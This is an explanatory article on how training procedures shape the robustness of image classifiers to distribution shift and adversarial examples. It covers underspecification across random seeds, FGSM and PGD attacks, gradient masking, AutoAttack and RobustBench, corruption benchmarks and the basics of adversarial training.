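# How training determines the robustness of deep learning models to distribution shift and adversarial inputs

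## Why can two models with the same test accuracy differ in robustness?

Robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps its accuracy when its inputs differ from its training data. A system that labels photographs, for example, may encounter fog, an unfamiliar camera, or an image that someone has altered to fool it. Developers mostly judge such a system by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on new examples from the same source as the training data. Researchers call this clean accuracy when they need to distinguish it from robustness, which it doesn't measure. Two networks with the same design can have the same test accuracy but differ by several percentage points on degraded images. Since the design is the same, the difference must come from the training.

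### How a network learns

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. A neural network classifier has adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. The architecture fixes how the weights combine with the input, and training sets their values. Much of the research on robustness uses CIFAR-10, a small dataset of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks.

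To do that, training needs a score to improve. The loss is a number that is large when the network's output for an example is wrong and near zero when it is confidently right. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.01 about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. A gradient step moves every weight a short way against its slope:

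$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x, y)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss on input $x$ with label $y$, $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. In practice, each step averages the gradient over a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. SGD is the simplest, and Adam, a common alternative, also rescales the step for each weight.

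The training procedure, as the term is used here, is everything that turns data into a trained model except the architecture. A developer can change any of these parts:

- the data, including augmentation (adding cropped, flipped or otherwise altered copies of the training images)
- the loss
- the optimizer
- the hyperparameters, meaning settings such as the learning rate and batch size
- the schedule: how long training runs, and how the learning rate changes on the way
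- the starting weights, which may be random or may come from earlier training on other data

Two models can also differ in their random seed, the number that determines the computer's random draws and so, typically, the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Because researchers choose seeds arbitrarily, varying the seed is useful in experiments.

### Shifted inputs and hostile inputs

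Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. One kind is common corruption, which degrades the input but isn't designed to fool the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 simulated corruptions, including fog, low-light noise and blur from camera motion, at five severities each to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a 1,000-class dataset. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, is a standard test.

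Under a natural shift, inputs differ from the training data without being degraded. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that image recognition systems that find cows on an alpine pasture miss or mislabel them on a beach.

Such failures often come from a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not after the shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink would be missing in a clinic that used the network before a doctor had examined the lesions.

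An adversarial example is an input changed slightly in a way chosen to make a model err. In the best-known one, a perturbation too faint to notice makes a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead of the weights, kept only the sign of each component, and moved every pixel value by 0.007 in that direction, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

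"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the large effect of small input changes to the number of inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. A photograph has many inputs, so tiny changes to each add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size has less effect because its contributions mostly cancel out.

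### Two kinds of risk

The quantity that ordinary training tries to make small is the standard risk:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[ L(\theta, x, y) \right]$$

The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes which examples occur and how often. The notation $(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}$ means an input and its label drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such draws. Because $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown, developers estimate the risk on a test set.

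Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average. For attacks of bounded size, their adversarial risk is

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. With $p=\infty$, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, as in the panda case. With $p=2$, it is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can choose the worst change for each example separately. The attacker can also leave the input unchanged, so $\rho$ can never be lower than $R$. Training that tries to reduce $\rho$ directly is called adversarial training.

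Under distribution shift, the loss is still an average, but over a different distribution $\mathcal{D}'$, such as foggy photographs or cows on beaches. A model can therefore do well on $R$ and badly under either shift or attack. For example, ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers keep only 0–10% accuracy under the attack that *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) considers, however accurate they are on clean images.

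### Many solutions with the same loss

Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that such networks can fit their training data perfectly and still behave very differently on other data. They trained a network with 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images after replacing every label with a random one. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and about 10% on the test set, which is chance. With the true labels, the same network again reached 100% in training, but 85.8% on the test set. Adding random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised test accuracy to 89.1% and left training accuracy at 100%.

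A toy case shows how the same thing happens with robustness. Suppose a model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the right answer is always $2x_1$, and the two features happen to be equal in the training data. Any two weights that add up to 2, such as (2, 0), (1, 1) or (3, −1), then give zero loss on the training set and on every test set from the same source. But these three models give different outputs when the features are no longer equal. At $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, the right answer is 2, and they return 2, 1 and 3. An attacker who can move each feature by up to $\epsilon$ can shift the output by up to $2\epsilon$ for the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1), but by up to $4\epsilon$ for (3, −1).

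The starting weights determine which of these solutions training produces. The two features are equal in every training example, so each gradient step adds the same amount to both weights. With the same data, loss and optimizer, a run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and a run that starts at (2, −2) ends at (3, −1). Neither run reaches (2, 0), the only one of the three solutions that still works after the shift.

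Zhang and colleagues show that a linear model with more weights than examples has infinitely many exact solutions, and that SGD started from zero reaches the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Researchers call such a preference the optimizer's implicit bias. Deep networks allow no such clean result, but the same reasoning applies. Goodfellow and colleagues argued early that a deep network can represent a function that resists attack, but that standard training does not require one, so the training procedure has to add that requirement. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the functions an architecture can express from the smaller set that training can reach. It is a position paper, and its own experiments use small networks on handwritten digits.

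Architecture also influences which solution a model reaches. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient training with random sampling from all the weight settings that fit the training data. Gradient training gave better test accuracy, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that settings that generalize well make up a larger share of those that fit the data than one might fear. The experiments used networks with weights of only +1 or −1 and at most 600 training images. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that randomly sampled solutions generalize worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. Both papers study ordinary test accuracy, and neither settles how architecture affects robustness.

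### Changing only the seed

D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. To detect this in full-sized networks, they retrained the same model many times, changing only an arbitrary choice each time. They checked that the ordinary test scores still matched, then ran stress tests.

For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one pretrained starting point, varying the seed and how they drew the new weights' initial values. The stress tests were ImageNet-C at its highest severity and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in parentheses.

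| Model | ImageNet | Pixelation | Contrast | Motion blur | Brightness | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 (0.1) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 10.0 (0.7) | 60.7 (0.3) | 25.9 (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2 (0.1) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 51.5 (0.8) | 72.3 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. Clean accuracy was also a poor predictor of which runs would handle corruptions well, so a developer who keeps the run with the best validation score may not be keeping the most robust one.

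The differences between seeds are small on ObjectNet, however. They are also minor compared with the effect of pixelation, which lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points. The seed experiment shows that the training data do not fully determine robustness, but it does not measure how much a deliberate change to the data or loss function would affect it.

The study also included ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, although there were only 287 images from the new camera. A hundred versions of the language model BERT, all fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same, had similar test scores (0.87 to 0.90), but the correlation between their gender associations for various jobs and actual US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

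D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the surgical ink problem. In the ink problem, the model with the best test score has to use the ink, because it carries information that the rest of the image may lack, so every well-trained copy will share the defect. In underspecification, a model without such a defect may achieve the same test score, but the training procedure returns a different model.

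*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports the same pattern in a speech recogniser fine-tuned with six random seeds. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different dataset, they spread over 8.57 points, and the seed that had scored best on the held-out recordings scored worst. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Turning off dropout in four of the runs left 78% of the spread on the study's main fairness measure. This points to data order, although the researchers did not control every source of randomness in the hardware.

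Some benchmarks find that the random seed adds little extra variation under distribution shift. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of real-world shifts, found an average standard deviation of 2.6% on shifted data and 2.0% on ordinary test data, after excluding two datasets with small test groups. It suggests that the extra variation may be small because it supplies training data from several domains and a shifted validation set for choosing among models. If so, better data can reduce some of the differences in robustness that a clean test set misses. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) also found that the seed made minimal difference in its tables of health and benefits data. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that, across many models, accuracy on shifted data often rises predictably with clean accuracy. This is compatible with seeds making a difference, since models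 with the same clean accuracy can still differ on shifted data even if a large lead in clean accuracy tends to carry over.

### Which procedures, and why

A researcher can find out which training procedures yield robust models by keeping the architecture fixed, changing one part of the procedure, and measuring robustness under a stated shift or attack. Explaining why a procedure works requires identifying a property of the learned solution that accounts for the gain in robustness and also predicts results in new cases.

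Such properties often fail to explain even ordinary test accuracy. SGD prefers small weights in linear models, but smaller weights do not always bring lower test error. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of handwritten digits before fitting them, the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, and the test error fell by half. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) write in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to its accuracy on new data, although the wider literature tends to explain the success of deep networks by a preference for "simple" solutions. Their argument covers only new data from the training distribution, not shifted or adversarial inputs.

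## How is robustness measured, and when does the measurement mislead?

No one can compute a large network's adversarial risk exactly, because that requires finding the worst allowed change to each image, which is computationally hard even for very small networks. Researchers instead run an attack, a program that searches for a change that makes the model err, and report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly. Errors in this number nearly always overstate the model's robustness, because a successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, while a failed one may only mean that the search was poor.

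Robust accuracy means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and allowed changes. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that without one, there may be no experiment that could disprove a defence's claims. They recommend testing against a white-box attacker, who knows the network, its weights and the defence, because a defender can't count on keeping a method secret. On CIFAR-10, most researchers let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, or change the image as a whole by a straight-line (L2) distance of up to 0.5. For ImageNet, the usual pixel limit is 4/255. Scores measured at different limits can't be compared.

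### One step or many

The two best-known attacks both follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes a single step of the full allowed size:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Against a linear model with two classes, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does as much damage as any change within the pixel limit can. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% under FGSM with a limit of a quarter of the brightness range.

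Deep networks are not linear, so the slopes at the original image may be wrong a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside its allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. Testers usually start the search from a random point within the range and often repeat it from several such points.

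Suppose an image has two pixels, of brightness 0.50 and 0.40, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.10. Changing them by $a$ and $b$ gives a loss of $2a - 0.4b + 20ab$, and the model errs when the loss exceeds 0.3. The slope of the loss is $2 + 20b$ for the first pixel and $20a - 0.4$ for the second. At the original image, these slopes are 2 and −0.4, so FGSM raises the first pixel by 0.10 and lowers the second by 0.10. The loss at (0.60, 0.30) is 0.04, so the model still answers correctly.

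PGD with a step size of 0.04 sets off in the same direction but then corrects itself:

| Step | Slopes before the step | Pixels after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0, −0.4 | 0.54, 0.36 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 1.2, 0.4 | 0.58, 0.40 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 2.0, 1.2 | 0.60, 0.44 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 2.8, 1.6 | 0.60, 0.48 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 3.6, 1.6 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.360 |

Once the first pixel is brighter, the second pixel's slope changes sign. Step 3 would take the first pixel to 0.62, and the projection returns it to 0.60. After step 4, the model gets the image wrong. A tester who had run only FGSM would have counted this image as robust.

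Accuracy under FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues designed the method to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, and Carlini and colleagues note that many defences stop it almost perfectly. Some of these defences work only because training has curved the loss around each image so much that a single gradient step goes in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

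Mądry and colleagues argued that attacks using gradients are "in some sense, universal" for current practice, because nearly all deep learning relies on the same kind of optimisation. If so, a model that withstands a thorough PGD search should withstand most other attacks too. The argument depends on the gradient being informative, and for many defences it is not.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides useful gradients from an attack without removing the adversarial examples. It can happen by accident. A classifier gives each class a score $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is then

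$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

where $y$ is the correct class. Every term shrinks towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. With two classes and a lead of 5 points for the correct one, the wrong class has a probability of 0.7%, and the attack still has a signal to follow. Now multiply all the scores by 40. The model makes exactly the same decisions, but the wrong class has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD stops moving, and the model looks perfectly robust.

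Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that almost every entry of a published CIFAR-10 network's gradient was zero. Dividing the network's scores by a constant doesn't change its decisions, but it let the same PGD attack find far more adversarial examples.

Other defences mask gradients by design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a machine learning conference, whose white-box robustness had been claimed but not proved. They found that seven depended on broken gradients. Some put a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values, in front of the network. Athalye and colleagues ran that step as usual but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient.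 For defences that transformed the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. A few defences ran a long optimisation loop on each image before classifying it, which made gradients vanish or explode. For these, Athalye and colleagues used a change of variables to avoid the loop.

These attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh, which kept 55%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences without broken gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

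Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a masked gradient. Each is a result that shouldn't occur if the attack is working:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack, which has no access to the gradient, beats a white-box one.
- Random sampling near an image finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit. Such an attacker could replace every image with plain grey, so accuracy should fall at least to the level of guessing.
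- A much larger allowed change doesn't make the attack more successful.

Researchers soon began to treat the absence of these signs as enough to rule out gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, they concluded that the five signs don't cover every case of masking, so a defence that shows none of them may still mask gradients.

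A more direct check tests the attack itself. The procedure in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) plants adversarial examples in the defended model and checks whether the attack can find them. If it can't, its failure on the original model is little evidence that the model is robust. The test would have exposed eleven of thirteen weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers. Most readers of those papers could not easily have spotted the problem without studying the attack code.

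### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Much of the error in measured robustness came from attacks that the defence's own designers had to tune. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove the need for tuning. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any one of them succeeds.

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** sets its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the allowed change and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far.
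- **Auto-PGD with a ratio loss** aims at nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss is immune to the rescaling problem.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that gives the image a different label, instead of the highest loss within a limit.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model per image.

In its basic form, the ratio loss is

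$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 40 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, and the loss stays the same.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for the remaining model the two figures were within 0.03 percentage points of each other. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. The table shows four CIFAR-10 networks: the adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues, and three that use defences by Atzmon and colleagues, by Pang and colleagues, and k-winners-take-all. The figures are percentages of test images that the network still classifies correctly.

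| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

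Against the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same result and the gradient-free attack does worse, as expected. On Pang's network, changing only the attack's loss changes the measured robustness from 89.5% to 0%. No single attack would have been enough to evaluate every network in the table. FAB, for example, works well on the first three networks but finds no adversarial examples on the fourth.

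RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Under its rules (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*), the organisers rerun each evaluation, and if anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, they publish the lower score next to AutoAttack's. They exclude models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at test time, because no standard attack evaluates those reliably. This makes the rankings more trustworthy but leaves out whole families of defences. By 2026 the leaderboard covered 186 adversarially trained models (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*), and the best of them on CIFAR-10 kept about 75% accuracy at the 8/255 limit.

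For a conventional network, the leaderboard figure is probably close to its true robustness. People have attacked Mądry and colleagues' network for years, and when Croce and colleagues compared the results, the three best attacks were within 0.07 percentage points of each other.

### Attacks designed for one defence

The k-winners-take-all network meets RobustBench's rules, yet AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness. The defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps between small plateaus, and the slope on one plateau can't be used to predict the loss on the next. Croce and colleagues noticed a warning sign: robust accuracy was more than 10 points lower under the gradient-free Square Attack than under the gradient attacks. They reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead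 of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack improves on the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points.

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it targets. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed one for k-winners-take-all in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. At every step they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed out the jumps. The attack cut the robust accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network that had also undergone adversarial training to 0.16%, from the 50.0% its designers had claimed. Adversarial training alone gives far higher robust accuracy than 0.16%, so adding k-winners-take-all had made the network less robust.

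This was one of thirteen defences from leading conferences, and Tramèr and colleagues broke all of them. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out what attacking their own defence would require, or had stopped the search too soon. Others maximised a loss that didn't measure whether the attack succeeded.

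One defence flags an image as adversarial if the model's scores shift too much when random noise is added. It easily catches images produced by PGD, on which the model is unusually confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image so that its scores approached those of an ordinary photograph from another class and stayed stable under noise. All of these images fooled the classifier and the detector flagged none, although its designers had reported a 71% detection rate.

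Another defence, a classifier with three networks and a random component, misclassified 5–10% of unaltered images on any given try, so an attacker could submit the same image until the model got it wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can replace adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein don't dispute this, and present AutoAttack only as the minimum test for a new defence. The two positions differ mostly in the kind of model they address. A fixed set of attacks works well on deterministic networks with ordinary gradients, which is what RobustBench admits, but badly on models designed to work differently.

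*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review by one independent researcher, cites two findings from 2025 that show the problem persists. TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some hyperparameters, and defences that clean up an image with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) fail once the attacker computes the gradients correctly. The first finding matters more for comparing training procedures, because a change in, say, the learning rate could raise measured robustness without making the model more robust.

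Even a perfect attack measures robustness only to the threat it covers. The same review cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine types of attack and 20 strengths in which accuracy against the worst attack was below random guessing. Carlini and colleagues still defend limiting attacks to small pixel changes, arguing that a model that fails against these will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

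### Average-case robustness

Some users care less about the worst case than about how often ordinary noise causes an error. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a model still answers correctly after a random change of limited size:

$$PR(x,\gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\left[f(x+\delta) = y\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and the random change $\delta$ comes from a stated distribution, such as uniform noise of up to $\gamma$ per pixel. This measure is easy to estimate by sampling, but sampling usually misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

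*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of robustness for 229 models on seven datasets. The table shows its results for three versions of ResNet-18, a small standard network, on CIFAR-10. Here, mild noise changes each pixel by up to 0.03 and strong noise by up to 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under mild noise | Under strong noise |
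|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| With PGD examples | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

A network trained with random noise is right 99.1% of the time under mild noise but never right under adversarial attack. A high average-case score therefore does not show how a network will perform in the worst case.

PRBench also concludes that adversarial training improves average-case robustness "for free" and usually beats methods designed to improve it. That conclusion depends on which images are counted. The noise scores cover only images that the network classified correctly without noise, on the reasoning that staying wrong under noise isn't robustness, while the attack scores cover all test images. Multiplying the noise scores by clean accuracy gives a rough figure for all test images. By this estimate, the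 network trained with noise gets 93% right under mild noise and the adversarially trained one 84%. Under strong noise they get 66% and 80%, so the better training procedure depends on how much noise the user expects.

The same experiments show how a weak attack can mislead. Another ResNet-18, trained to do well on the worst of several random draws of noise, kept 41.8% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 33.5% under twenty. An attack with a different loss reduced its accuracy to zero. A drop in accuracy when the number of steps doubles is a sign that the attack hasn't finished searching.

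### Scoring models on corrupted images

Corruptions are easier to measure than attacks, since nobody has to search for anything. The tester runs the model on degraded images and counts the errors. The difficulty lies in combining the results, because some corruptions do much more damage than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich handle this by comparing each model with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Their earlier paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), defines the corruption error of a model $f$ on a corruption $c$ as

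$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that the model gets wrong at severity $s$. Averaging over all 15 corruptions gives the mean corruption error (mCE), and lower is better. If a new network misclassifies 60% of foggy images on average and AlexNet 80%, its corruption error for fog is 75%.

That figure may simply mean that the new network is better at everything. Relative corruption error accounts for this by subtracting each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones before comparing the networks. If the new network gets 24% of clean images wrong and AlexNet 43%, fog adds 36 points of error to the first and 37 to the second, for a relative corruption error of 97%. The new network makes fewer mistakes in fog, but fog raises its error rate almost as much as AlexNet's. Hendrycks and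 Dietterich found the same pattern in real networks, where relative robustness to corruption barely changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets that followed.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C test, and reports a plain average error alongside the mCE. RobustBench averages accuracy over corruptions and severities without normalizing by AlexNet's error. Differences in training data can also make comparisons misleading. ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it hasn't seen, so its creators ask developers not to train on any of its 75 combinations of corruption and severity.

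### Natural shifts and effective robustness

Researchers need new data to measure robustness to a natural shift. CIFAR-10.1 is a new sample of images for CIFAR-10's ten classes, and CINIC-10 draws on a different source of images. ObjectNet is a similar test set for ImageNet. WILDS includes medical images from a hospital that supplied no training data.

An average over such a test set can hide a failing subgroup. Suppose a test set has 950 photographs of cows on pasture and 50 of cows on beaches, and a model recognises 98% of the pasture cows and 30% of the beach cows. Its average accuracy is 94.6%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group it handles worst, is 30%. This measure requires groups to be defined in advance, and it is noisy when groups are small. With only 50 beach photographs, the 30% has a standard error of about 6 points.

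A harder problem is the pattern from *Accuracy on the Line*: better models tend to do better everywhere, so a developer who improves a model in any way at all may see its score under shift go up. Effective robustness removes this part of the gain:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{accuracy under shift} - \text{accuracy predicted from clean accuracy}$$

The prediction comes from a line fitted to many ordinarily trained models. Suppose that line predicts 66% accuracy under shift for a model with 80% clean accuracy, and 77% for a model with 90%. Model A scores 80% on clean data and 71% under shift, so its effective robustness is 5 points. Model B scores 90% and 77%, so its effective robustness is zero. B is still the better choice for a user because it makes fewer mistakes on both clean and shifted data, but only A's training procedure improves robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

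*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most techniques for improving robustness did not help on natural shifts, and robustness to synthetic changes such as noise, simulated weather and adversarial attacks often carried over to them little or not at all. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which still left a large gap between accuracy on the standard and shifted test sets.

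The RobustBench results can't show whether adversarial training helped with distribution shift itself. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. But these models often had higher clean accuracy too, and the comparison used raw accuracy. Despite the apparent conflict, Croce and colleagues consider their findings broadly consistent with those of Taori and colleagues.

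The line is a pattern in the models that people have tested, and it may not hold for the next shift. The surgical ink from the skin lesion network shows how it could fail. If models differ mainly in how heavily they rely on the ink, those that rely on it most will score highest on the original test and lowest in a clinic where patients' skin is unmarked. Higher clean accuracy would then predict lower accuracy under shift. The speech recognisers of Ginjala and colleagues showed such a reversal, but it could be chance, because there were only six runs and their clean scores were almost identical. The pattern breaks down more thoroughly under adversarial attacks, because ordinary networks fail under them however accurate they are on clean inputs.

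Effective robustness is also only as reliable as the line used to calculate it. If the reference models scatter widely around that line, or a new model is far more accurate than all of them, scoring a few points above the prediction may not be evidence of robustness.

### Reading a robustness claim

Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist for evaluating defences, together with a warning not to follow it mindlessly, since a useless defence could pass every item. A reader with less time can start with these questions:

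- What change to the input does the claim cover, and how large may it be?
- What is the clean accuracy, and does the robustness score count all test images or only those the model first got right?
- For attacks, did the testers go beyond FGSM and a few steps of PGD, and did they include an attack without gradients?
- Did someone try to break this particular defence, preferably someone who hadn't designed it?
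- Does the attack succeed completely when the allowed change is very large?
- For corruptions, did the training data include the ones in the test?
- For natural shifts, is the model better than its clean accuracy predicts, and how does it do on its worst group?
- How many training runs does the result rest on, and is the gain larger than the difference between seeds?

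## How does adversarial training work, and how does it fail?

Adversarial training is ordinary training with an attack inside it. Before every weight update, a program alters the training images to raise the current network's loss, and the network then learns from the altered images. The goal is to find the weights with the lowest adversarial risk, which Mądry and colleagues expressed as a min-max problem. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, where the attacker changes each image by $\delta_i$, the problem is

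$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The attack works on the maximum while the weights stay fixed, and the weight updates work on the minimum.

### The training loop

For each batch of images, the program does the following:

1. It attacks the current network with $N$ steps of PGD from a random start, which gives an altered copy of every image.
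2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels.
3. It updates the weights and throws the altered images away.

The program can't prepare the altered images in advance because they are designed to fool the current network, and every update changes the network.

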